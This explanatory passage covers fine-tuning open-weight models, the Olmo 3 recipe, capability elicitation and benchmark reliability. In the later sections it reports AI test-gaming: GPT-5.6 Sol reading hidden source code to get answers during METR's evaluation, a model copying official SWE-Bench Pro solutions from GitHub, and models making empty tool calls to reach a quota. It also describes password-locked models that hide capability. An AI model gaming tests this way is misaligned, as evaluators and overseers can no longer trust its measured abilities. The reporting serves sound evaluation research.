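Someone who gets a model running may still want it to behave differently, for example to write in a hospital's report format or use a company's private programming tools. Instructions in the prompt can do part of this, but fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples, can do more. The first obstacle is usually memory, because training a model takes several times as much memory as running it.

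### How LoRA works

A weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns contains *dk* numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts all of them. LoRA, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, instead adds a correction:

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The matrix *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, so their product has the same shape as *W*. The user chooses the rank *r* and also *α*, which sets the strength of the correction. Training adjusts only *A* and *B*, which together contain *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16:

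full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

LoRA: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8%

In return, the correction can combine only 16 independent patterns of change, while a full update could combine 4,096. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) explains that LoRA is based on the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only a few such patterns.

*B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the holder can add the correction to *W* permanently, and the adapted model then needs no more computation to run than the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) notes. Alternatively, the holder can keep *A* and *B* in a separate file, called an adapter. vLLM and SGLang can apply many adapters to one shared copy of a model within the same batch, so a host can keep its batches full even when each customer has a different adapted model.

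### A memory budget

In a common set-up, full fine-tuning needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient (which indicates how to change the weight), 8 for two running averages, and 4 for a more precise copy of the weight. Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion parameters, therefore needs 128 gigabytes.

LoRA needs the extra 14 bytes only for the adapter. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a rank-256 adapter on all layers of this model has 0.70 billion parameters. At rank 16, that becomes

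0.70 billion × 16/256 ≈ 44 million parameters

44 million × 16 bytes ≈ 0.7 gigabytes

QLoRA also stores the original weights in 4 bits and converts them back to 16 bits piece by piece when a calculation needs them.

| Gigabytes for Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Gradients and other training data for them | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter, including its own training data | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
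| Total | 128 | 16.7 | 4.7 |

The table leaves out the intermediate results of each calculation, which can add many gigabytes when the training texts are long. Even so, QLoRA makes it possible to fine-tune this model on an ordinary gaming card. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) credits QLoRA with making a 65-billion-parameter model trainable on a single GPU without a loss of performance. The weights of a model that size take up 32.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, while full fine-tuning would need about 1,040 gigabytes.

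Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would take 44.8 terabytes of memory (2.8 trillion parameters × 16 bytes each), which is about what 250 B200 GPUs hold. Thinking Machines estimates that training an adapter takes only slightly more hardware than running the model. For K3 that still means more than 16 B200s, so adapting it is also out of reach for anyone who has the weights but can't afford to serve them.

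LoRA saves much less computation than memory. Training multiplies by each matrix once to produce an output and once to pass the error back to earlier layers, and a third multiplication calculates the matrix's own gradient. LoRA replaces only the third with something smaller. For an *N* by *N* matrix, the share of the work that remains is

(2*N*² + 6*Nr*) / 3*N*²

or about 67% for *N* = 4,096 and *r* = 16.

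### When an adapter is enough

John Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines, a company that sells fine-tuning, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512. They found no meaningful difference on small and medium-sized datasets. On larger ones, learning slowed once the adapter reached its capacity, which happened earlier at lower ranks. LoRA also did worse than full fine-tuning when training used very large batches, and raising the rank didn't help. In the supervised tests, they measured how well the models predicted text, which is less noisy than a benchmark but a less direct measure of whether the models give useful answers.

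LoRA's results depended heavily on which layers had adapters and on the learning rate (the size of each training step). The original LoRA paper recommended adapters only on the attention layers, but Schulman and his colleagues got far better results from the other layers, which hold most of the parameters. An attention-only adapter with 0.25 billion parameters did worse than one with 0.24 billion on those other layers. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning did. LoRA performs badly if either choice is wrong, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement about it.

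mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the comparison independently on Qwen3-4B, with 6,400 supervised examples. LoRA again matched full fine-tuning, and again at about ten times the learning rate. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is, whereas Thinking Machines found a wider range of good values in reinforcement learning. The same survey reports that LoRA makes a model forget less of what it knew before, an advantage for someone who wants to add one skill and keep the rest.

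As a rule of thumb, a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorizing a text takes at most about 1 bit per token. That gives the rank-16 adapter above a capacity of roughly 88 million tokens, and the rank-256 one about 1.4 billion. A few thousand examples of a company's reports would fit easily. The millions of long examples in a general post-training recipe probably wouldn't, though a model can learn the pattern in its examples without memorizing them.

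### Why reinforcement learning needs so little room

In supervised training, every token of an example teaches the model something. Reinforcement learning lets the model try a task and then rewards or penalizes the attempt. A common method makes several attempts at each problem and gives attempt *i* the advantage

*A*ᵢ = reward of attempt *i* − average reward of the group

Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. Training makes all the tokens of a right attempt more likely and those of a wrong one less likely. Each attempt provides only one number for training, roughly one bit of information, however long it is.

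In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems:

10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, which is plenty. In the tests, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites a separate study in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning on LLaMA-7B, with human preferences as the reward.

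These models were small, and Schulman's team tested only mathematics. The argument also assumes a single reward at the end of each attempt. Rewarding intermediate steps gives the model more information, which may require a larger adapter. Reinforcement learning can make rare successes common, but if all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

### The Olmo 3 recipe

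The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, published the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 turned a 32-billion-parameter base model, which had only learned to predict text, into a reasoning model called Think.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 2.25 million examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. Most questions came from public collections. Two open-weight models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers, and the team removed incomplete reasoning and code that failed its tests. Because nobody can calculate the best learning rate in advance, the team tried four at once, on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours:

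4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 GPU-hours

The published model is a weighted average of two of the four runs, so anyone copying the recipe can skip the other two and halve the cost.

The second stage was direct preference optimization (DPO). Each example has a question *x*, a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻. In its basic form, the method minimizes

−log σ( *β* [ log *p*(*y*⁺|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁺|*x*) − log *p*(*y*⁻|*x*)/*p*₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ] )

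where *p* is the probability under the model in training, *p*₀ the probability under the model before this stage, *β* a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more strongly than it did before. Ai2 used 200,000 pairs. To make them cheaply, it took the better answers from Qwen3 32B and the worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model of the same family.

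The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against tests, and checked whether a reply obeyed instructions such as a word limit. For ordinary conversation, where no such check exists, another model graded the replies.

The table gives the scores after each stage. The dollar amounts assume $2 per GPU-hour, the price the Olmo team itself uses.

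| | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement | Longer reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 36,900 for four runs | up to 1,150 per run | 26,900 | 112,900 more |
| Cost | $74,000 | $2,300 | $54,000 | $226,000 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
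| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning probably made the largest difference. The base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the fine-tuned model scored 95.6%, though under different test conditions. Preference training was by far the cheapest stage and produced good gains in mathematics and programming for its cost. The longer reinforcement run cost more than the other runs in the table combined. It most improved how well the model followed exact instructions, but its training prompts included constraints from IFBench's companion training set, so the 20-point gain may not carry over fully to other kinds of instruction.

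These sums understate the actual cost. Crashes, failed runs and tests of intermediate checkpoints extended post-training to nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $442,000 if Ai2 had to pay for the whole cluster. The base model took another 47 days.

LoRA would cut little from the reinforcement stage. Of the 28 servers, 20 did nothing but generate attempts, and the 8 that updated the weights spent three-quarters of their time waiting. Better engineering saved far more. For the 7-billion-parameter model, one pass through the data initially took 9 servers 14 days. After improvements to the software, it took 5 servers 7 days:

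9 × 8 × 24 × 14 = 24,192 GPU-hours, or about $48,000

5 × 8 × 24 × 7 = 6,720 GPU-hours, or about $13,000

The biggest improvement came from sending new weights to the generation GPUs while they kept running. Ai2 published this code, so others who hold model weights can get this saving for free.

Outsiders have already run parts of these recipes. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, repeated the preference stage of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model on eight GPUs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran the post-training of an older Olmo model and found that the published code averaged the training loss by default, while the log of Ai2's own run shows that Ai2 had summed it. Such a difference can change how much each example counts, and an outsider without the log would have been unlikely to notice it.

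### Learning from a stronger model

Olmo's supervised stage is an example of distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from the output of another (the teacher). In the simplest form, the teacher writes an answer *y* to a question *x*, and training minimizes

−Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the student's probability for each next token. A richer form makes the student match the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, including those the teacher didn't choose. That requires access to the probabilities, which anyone who runs an open-weight teacher has.

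Distillation lets a small developer benefit from reinforcement learning that someone else paid for. It also explains part of the remaining gap between Olmo 3 Think 7B, which scored 77.8 on MMLU, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B, which scored 85.4. Ettinger and colleagues attribute Qwen's lead on knowledge mainly to distillation from Alibaba's largest model.

At some point, imitating a stronger model stops helping. When the Olmo team continued supervised training of a 7-billion-parameter model on answers from Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, even though Qwen3 32B scored 83.2. The team suspects that these answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. The same answers helped in preference training, where pairing them with a tiny model's bad answers raised the average to 72.9.

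Even the most open recipe, Olmo's, depends on models that other organizations trained. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists three closed OpenAI models among the sources for Olmo's Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. If strong teacher models became unavailable, small developers would lose their cheapest source of training data.

### Training an agent

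A program can check a maths answer in a fraction of a second. But to train a coding agent, the developer needs a complete software project for every task, with the right versions of its dependencies and tests that check whether a solution is correct.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), MiniMax's technical report on its M2 models, describes how the company builds these environments. MiniMax starts with pull requests, which are code changes proposed on GitHub, and keeps those that the project accepted and that include tests. An agent then writes a script that installs the project in a container. If the installation fails, the agent reads the error and tries again. Installation is hardest for languages such as Java and C++, where compilers and libraries have to be compatible.

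For a bug fix, the pipeline looks for two kinds of tests. Some must fail before the fix and pass afterwards, which shows that the agent repaired the fault. Others must pass both before and after, which shows that it didn't break anything else. MiniMax keeps the task only if the original programmer's fix passes them all. Another model then compares the description with the tests and fills in missing information, since a test may check for something the description leaves out. Finally, the pipeline makes more tasks from the same project by adding bugs, merging several changes into one, or asking the agent to write the test instead of the fix.

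MiniMax also turned Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks. It removed hints such as file paths and favoured versions that a model seldom solved at the first attempt. Tests alone aren't enough for tasks that involve building a whole application, so an agent opens each finished program, clicks through it and grades how it behaves.

A rough calculation shows why MiniMax automates so much of this. The SWE-Bench Pro V2 team spent 404 hours correcting its benchmark, or about 38 minutes per task. At that rate, 10,000 training tasks would take 6,300 hours, more than three years of one engineer's work. Eight attempts at each task would process about 320 billion tokens, if each attempt takes as many as Qwen3.7-Max needed on ProgramBench. At K3's full-load cost of $0.054 per million tokens, those tokens would cost only about $17,000, though containers and weight updates would add to the cost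 of real training.

MiniMax's scores suggest that new environments help mainly with the kind of task they contain. Between M2.5 and M2.7, the company added data on writing whole code repositories, and its score on an internal test of that skill rose from 26.6 to 39.8. Its score on the repair tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 55.4 to 56.2. MiniMax also claims that M2.7 handles 30 to 50% of the daily work on the company's reinforcement learning experiments. Raschka writes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that outsiders can't reproduce this figure, but that the runnable environments are a large part of the training recipe.

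Once the environments exist, efficient training software can also save money. MiniMax computes the shared history of an agent's steps only once, and reports that this made training up to 40 times as fast. Its system also records the requests a harness sends to the model, so it can train the model in that harness without access to the harness's internal code. A holder of open weights could use the same approach to fit a model to a particular harness.

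Agent training can also make a model much worse. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can train other agents, MiniMax M3 used the Codex harness to try to improve a smaller model. A naming mismatch in its set-up cancelled 224 of 455 attempts. M3 then trained a LoRA adapter on 72 recordings, including 26 cancelled attempts that it had marked as failures, and left out the tool results between the model's replies. The smaller model solved 33 of 100 SWE-bench tasks before training but only 9 afterwards, because its reasoning often ran on until it hit the length limit. The run was inexpensive, and a larger budget would not have fixed these problems.

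### What cheap adaptation cannot supply

Fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses the knowledge it already has. From the end of the supervised stage to the end of the longer reinforcement run, Olmo's MMLU score rose by 1.1 points, while its score on PopQA, a test of facts about less famous people and things, fell from 33.1 to 30.9. Ai2 got a larger MMLU gain before post-training by training the base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected text, which raised the score from 71.7 to 76.9. That took about a day and a half on 1,024 GPUs, or roughly $74,000. Those who can't afford this can give the model a search tool to look up missing facts. This works well for a company's own documents, but less well for a field in which the model needs broad knowledge to choose what to search for.

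Large-scale reinforcement learning also remains out of reach for most people who have open weights. Ai2 stopped its longer run after 21 days, while scores were still rising, because it had no more computing power to spare. A small adapter can store what a model learns in such a run, but the run still requires generating millions of long attempts. Training DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, required 5.3 million.

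Whatever their budget, people adapting an open model can start only from the checkpoints its developer has released. Post-training firmly sets a model's behavior, and anyone who wants different behavior may have to undo some of that training. Starting from the base model avoids this, but Alibaba never released the base version of Qwen 3 32B. Ai2 publishes a checkpoint after every stage, and so do the Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 8B, according to *Represented but misread* (2026). This makes it possible, for instance, to keep the supervised stage and replace only the preference training. However, the models released this way are much smaller than K3. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which Ai2 calls the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, still trailed Qwen 3 32B by 7 points on LiveCodeBench.

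## Finding out what a model can do: evaluation and elicitation

A holder who runs an open model and gets 40% on a test doesn't know whether 40% is all the weights can do. A better prompt, a larger budget or some fine-tuning might bring the same file to 55%. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a holder obtains and the best score obtainable from the same weights under a stated budget *B*:

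gap = best score(*B*) − holder's score

The budget belongs in the definition because an agent can do things with fifty million tokens per task that it can't do with one million.

Nobody can measure the best score directly. Someone who reaches 55% has shown that at least 55% is possible, so the gap in the example above is at least 15 points. Failed attempts to reach 56% don't show that it's impossible, because the right prompt may not have occurred to anyone. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if it does so with some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself. A request to translate like a professional is reasonable,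 but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary isn't. Finding a reasonable prompt that works proves that the model possesses the capability, but failing to find one, however long the search, doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

This definition excludes capabilities that fine-tuning could bring out. For open-weight models, the gap has to include them, because anyone with the weights can train the model further.

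### Prompts, tools and compute-equivalent gains

The cheapest way to close the gap is to change the prompt, and giving the model tools comes next. It's hard to compare the benefits of such methods when each comes from a different test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* reaches some score with the help of a method, and a model without the method would need compute *C*′ to match it. Then

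compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

One case is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers had taught it to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts and arithmetic. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so on these tests, learning to use tools improved the smaller model more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have.

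| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests | none | 5 to 50 times as much |
| A request to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10 times as much |
| Tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on three kinds of question | 0.1% | unchanged |
| 100 attempts, with a trained model choosing the best | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times as much |
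| Training on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | unchanged |

The one-time cost was usually below 1% of the original training cost. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. One web-browsing method cost 0.01%, which would be $5,000.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and didn't count the cost of labour, which may well be the largest expense for a small team. Most of the gains are also specific to one kind of task, whereas extra training compute tends to help across tasks. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into the weights of models such as Kimi K3, so anyone who downloads them already has those gains and can't add them again.

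Prompting can still bring smaller gains, but they depend on the model. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which presents the open-source harness Simple Strands Agent, reports that telling Claude models to make 50 or more tool calls helped them check facts instead of theorizing. Gemini and Grok models made empty calls just to reach the number. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, compared harnesses and found that neither Claude Code nor Codex beat METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

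### Repeated attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For a task with a 5% chance per attempt, this gives

10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

50 attempts: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

But the holder still has to find the right answer among the 50. Someone who picks one at random will be right 5% of the time, the same as with a single attempt.

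Most real checks are neither perfect nor useless. Suppose a set of software tests passes every correct solution but also 10% of the wrong ones. Among the solutions that pass, the share that is correct is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 34%

With 50 attempts, at least one solution will almost certainly pass, so the holder ends up with a correct one about 34% of the time instead of 92%. Another thousand attempts wouldn't raise that figure, but tests that passed only 5% of the wrong solutions would raise it to 51%.

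The formula also applies to a single task, not to an average across tasks. A model that scores 5% on a whole test may have a 10% chance of solving each task in one half and no chance on the rest. It would then never solve more than half the tasks, even with unlimited attempts.

An agent can also use its budget to improve one attempt by running its code, reading the error and trying again. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compares this approach with independent attempts, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard programming tasks. With 1,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 80.0% and a single agent with feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, independent attempts solved 77.8% and the agent solved 93.3%. The sample is tiny, with each task worth 6.7 points, but the difference is large and makes sense because an error message contains information that a fresh attempt lacks.

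Long sessions eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, to compare the quality of solutions at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. If one person makes ten independent attempts and another makes one, the odds are 10 to 1 that the first person has the best of the eleven, which corresponds to a difference of 400 Elo points. So every tenfold increase in the budget for independent attempts adds 400 points, provided that someone can tell which solution is best. On all four benchmarks, a longer session kept improving the result, but past a certain length, spending the extra tokens on fresh attempts would have improved it more.

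### How large a budget to allow

Testers usually limit the tokens, steps or time that an agent may use, and until recently raising the limit made little difference. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular found that in cybersecurity this changed with models released from about November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

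At the higher limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each would therefore cost

100 × 5 × $10 = $5,000

which a small company can afford occasionally, though not after every change to a prompt. Someone with their own hardware may pay much less. If every attempt used all 50 million tokens, the same test would process 25 billion. The 16-GPU machine that serves K3 can process about 680 million tokens per hour on ordinary coding sessions, so it would need roughly 37 hours. The team of five that leaves such a machine idle for most of the week could run the test over a weekend for little more than the price of the electricity.

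AISI's *More compute, more capability* extends the work to other fields. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When the limit on AISI's narrow cyber tasks rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest task that the best models could complete with 80% reliability went from about 2 hours of human work to 14. No model completed one exercise, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million tokens. Fifteen attempts with 2 million tokens each would use as many tokens as one attempt with 30 million, but on this evidence none of them would succeed.

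AISI therefore treats a score as a lower bound if it's still rising with the budget when the test stops. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual budget, probably because an agent can't check its own medical advice the way it can check code. Weaker models also level off sooner. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which studies the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench, small open models that fit on one GPU, such as Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, solved many more tasks with a larger budget but still levelled off below the stronger models.

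A flat result may also come from the test itself. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro gained almost nothing from a higher budget on a set of security exercises, but the run had a low cap, so it showed little high-budget behaviour. Readers of a leaderboard often can't tell what cap applied. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the leaderboards for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro don't report a token limit, and its estimates for SWE-Bench Pro range from 473,000 to 16 million tokens per attempt. A holder who scores below the published figure may have a faulty set-up or may only have used fewer tokens.

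### Fine-tuning as a way of testing

Fine-tuning usually takes more resources than the other methods, but it can bring out abilities that no prompt does. Greenblatt and colleagues studied how reliably it works. Nobody knows how much hidden ability an ordinary model has, so they trained models of about seven billion parameters to answer well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they fine-tuned these locked models without the password and measured how much of the original performance came back.

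For programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases without good demonstrations, as long as the researchers could recognize a good answer and the model started from tolerable examples. But when demonstrations were often wrong, adding more didn't restore full performance. A small holder is therefore more likely to lack an expert who can write or judge a few good answers than to lack GPU time. The result is less certain to carry over to abilities that nobody hid on purpose, since a model may never have learned to combine its knowledge in the way a task requires.

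OpenAI's study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shows what a tester with far more money can add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release, to see how dangerous malicious users could make it. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system and assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time.

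The fine-tuned model still did worse overall than o3, an OpenAI model already on the market. It improved substantially in biology, where it beat o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and fell short on the rest. In cybersecurity, the gain was within the margin of error. Additional methods, including supervised training and choosing among several possible next steps, added no more than four points. Extrapolating from repeated attempts, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded that neither version reached the "High" level of risk.

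OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer because it wanted to release the model. Wallace and colleagues list reasons why others might do better, such as more training data and more elaborate tools, so their result, like others of its kind, is a lower bound. The model also predates those that AISI found able to use very large budgets. Still, the cybersecurity result is informative about the elicitation gap, because one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world could add little in that field to what anyone could download. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained the model extensively as an agent.

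### What a reliable test costs

All of this assumes that the test measures what it should, and ensuring that can take a lot of work. When Dan and colleagues audited SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that many developers already used, they repaired 391 of its 731 public tasks and dropped another 89, which together make up 66% of the tasks.

In the last of three rounds, AI systems compared each task's instructions with its tests and read through failed runs, and flagged 200 tasks as suspect. Twenty-three contracted engineers then spent 404 hours adjudicating the flags, about two hours per flagged task. Whenever they changed an instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. At an assumed $100 per hour, the adjudication cost about $40,000. Running Claude Code on all 642 remaining tasks costs about

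642 × $2.90 ≈ $1,900

so the engineers' time cost roughly twenty times as much as one full test.

Some of the faults made models look weaker than they are. One task asked for a program that lists installed Mac applications. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions never told the model to remove the ".app" ending, so some runs returned "Sample.app". No model had solved the task before the engineers added the missing requirement, but all five systems tested solved it afterward. A tester who didn't know about the fault might have spent weeks trying to elicit an ability the models already had.

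Other faults made models look stronger. One leading model copied the official solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it had apparently solved. It solved only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked, and the 114 lost tasks are worth 16 percentage points on the original benchmark. In the new version, the agent can connect only to the model during its run. Every solution is also graded in a fresh copy of the environment, so changes the agent made outside its solution have no effect.

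Scale AI and Reflection AI, the companies behind the audit, published the repaired tasks, the grading scripts and the records of 5,778 runs. A holder who couldn't have paid for the audit can use its results for free. But blocking the network doesn't stop a model from reproducing a solution from its training data, so public tasks can become less useful over time.

### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into cheating that it couldn't simply block. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it found hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

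| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could have. Leaving such attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

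METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. Its estimates are rough even without this problem. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it gave an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The problem is also not limited to Sol, since AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

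METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so testers may have to elicit honest attempts. To catch cheating, they have to read what the model did. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning under a confidentiality agreement that required the company's approval before publication. METR states that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. People who test open-weight models can read the reasoning and publish their findings without anyone's permission.

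### Rich testers and many testers

With more money, evaluators can use larger budgets, repeat tests more often, run private tests that no developer has trained on, and hire more people. METR's 2024 guide to elicitation describes a procedure that a small, experienced team should be able to complete within a month once the team is set up, but it warns that finding and correcting a model's failures takes a lot of labour.

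The definition of the gap also gives holders of open models an advantage. Tests can only establish a lower bound on a model's best possible score, so a published result can raise that bound but never lower it. If one of a thousand testers publishes a better prompt or harness for an open model, the other 999 can use it the same day. Public bodies also contribute results. AISI tested the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks and found that they performed as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Holders can learn from that figure, but they can't repeat the test because AISI keeps many of its tasks private.

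Independent testers often fall short of this ideal, however. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the language models tested in academic papers with the best model available at the time. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the papers don't state when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 that do state it, the median gap was only 3.52 points, but these may also be the more careful papers. Only 21% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on, and without that detail, others with access to the same model will find the results hard to reproduce.

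Nor can public benchmarks show a holder how well a model does the holder's own work. A hospital or an accounting firm has to write its own test, and small tests are imprecise. If two versions of a system each solve about half of *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.5 / *n*)

A test with 50 tasks can detect only differences of about 20 percentage points or more, so it would miss most of the improvements that a better prompt or harness usually brings. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 770 tasks. Running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task reduces the number needed, but someone who knows the work still has to write each task and decide what counts as correct.

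## Usage data and the improvement of deployed systems

Writing realistic test tasks by hand is slow, but a system with many users collects them continuously, along with evidence of how well it handled each one. Whoever runs the system can use these records to improve it. Someone who has only downloaded the weights starts without them.

### From one correction to a new version

Suppose the agent that fixed the login test proposes an edit, and the programmer keeps most of it but rewrites one line. The harness can log the request, the files the model saw, the versions of the model and its instructions, the proposed edit and the programmer's final code. Developers need this context to work out later what the model should have done differently.

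The developer can turn the record into a test case by restoring the project to its earlier state and giving the same request to the next version. The record can also become a training example, with the programmer's final code as the answer to imitate. It can also supply a reward for reinforcement learning, which trains the model to make more edits like those users keep and fewer like those they reject. The developer then runs the new version on stored tests and often gives it to a random share of users first, to compare their behaviour with everyone else's (an A/B test). If the results are good, the developer releases the new version to all users and begins the next round of logging.

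Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has published more about this loop than most. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and the editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes CursorBench, an internal test set drawn from its own engineers' sessions. One task consists of a piece of the code, a set of production logs and a terse complaint that a job reports failure even though its later attempts succeeded. The logs contain irrelevant warnings, and the real cause is a fault in a build tool. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public versions of SWE-bench, and the median task description is much shorter than in public benchmarks.

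### Improvements inside and outside the weights

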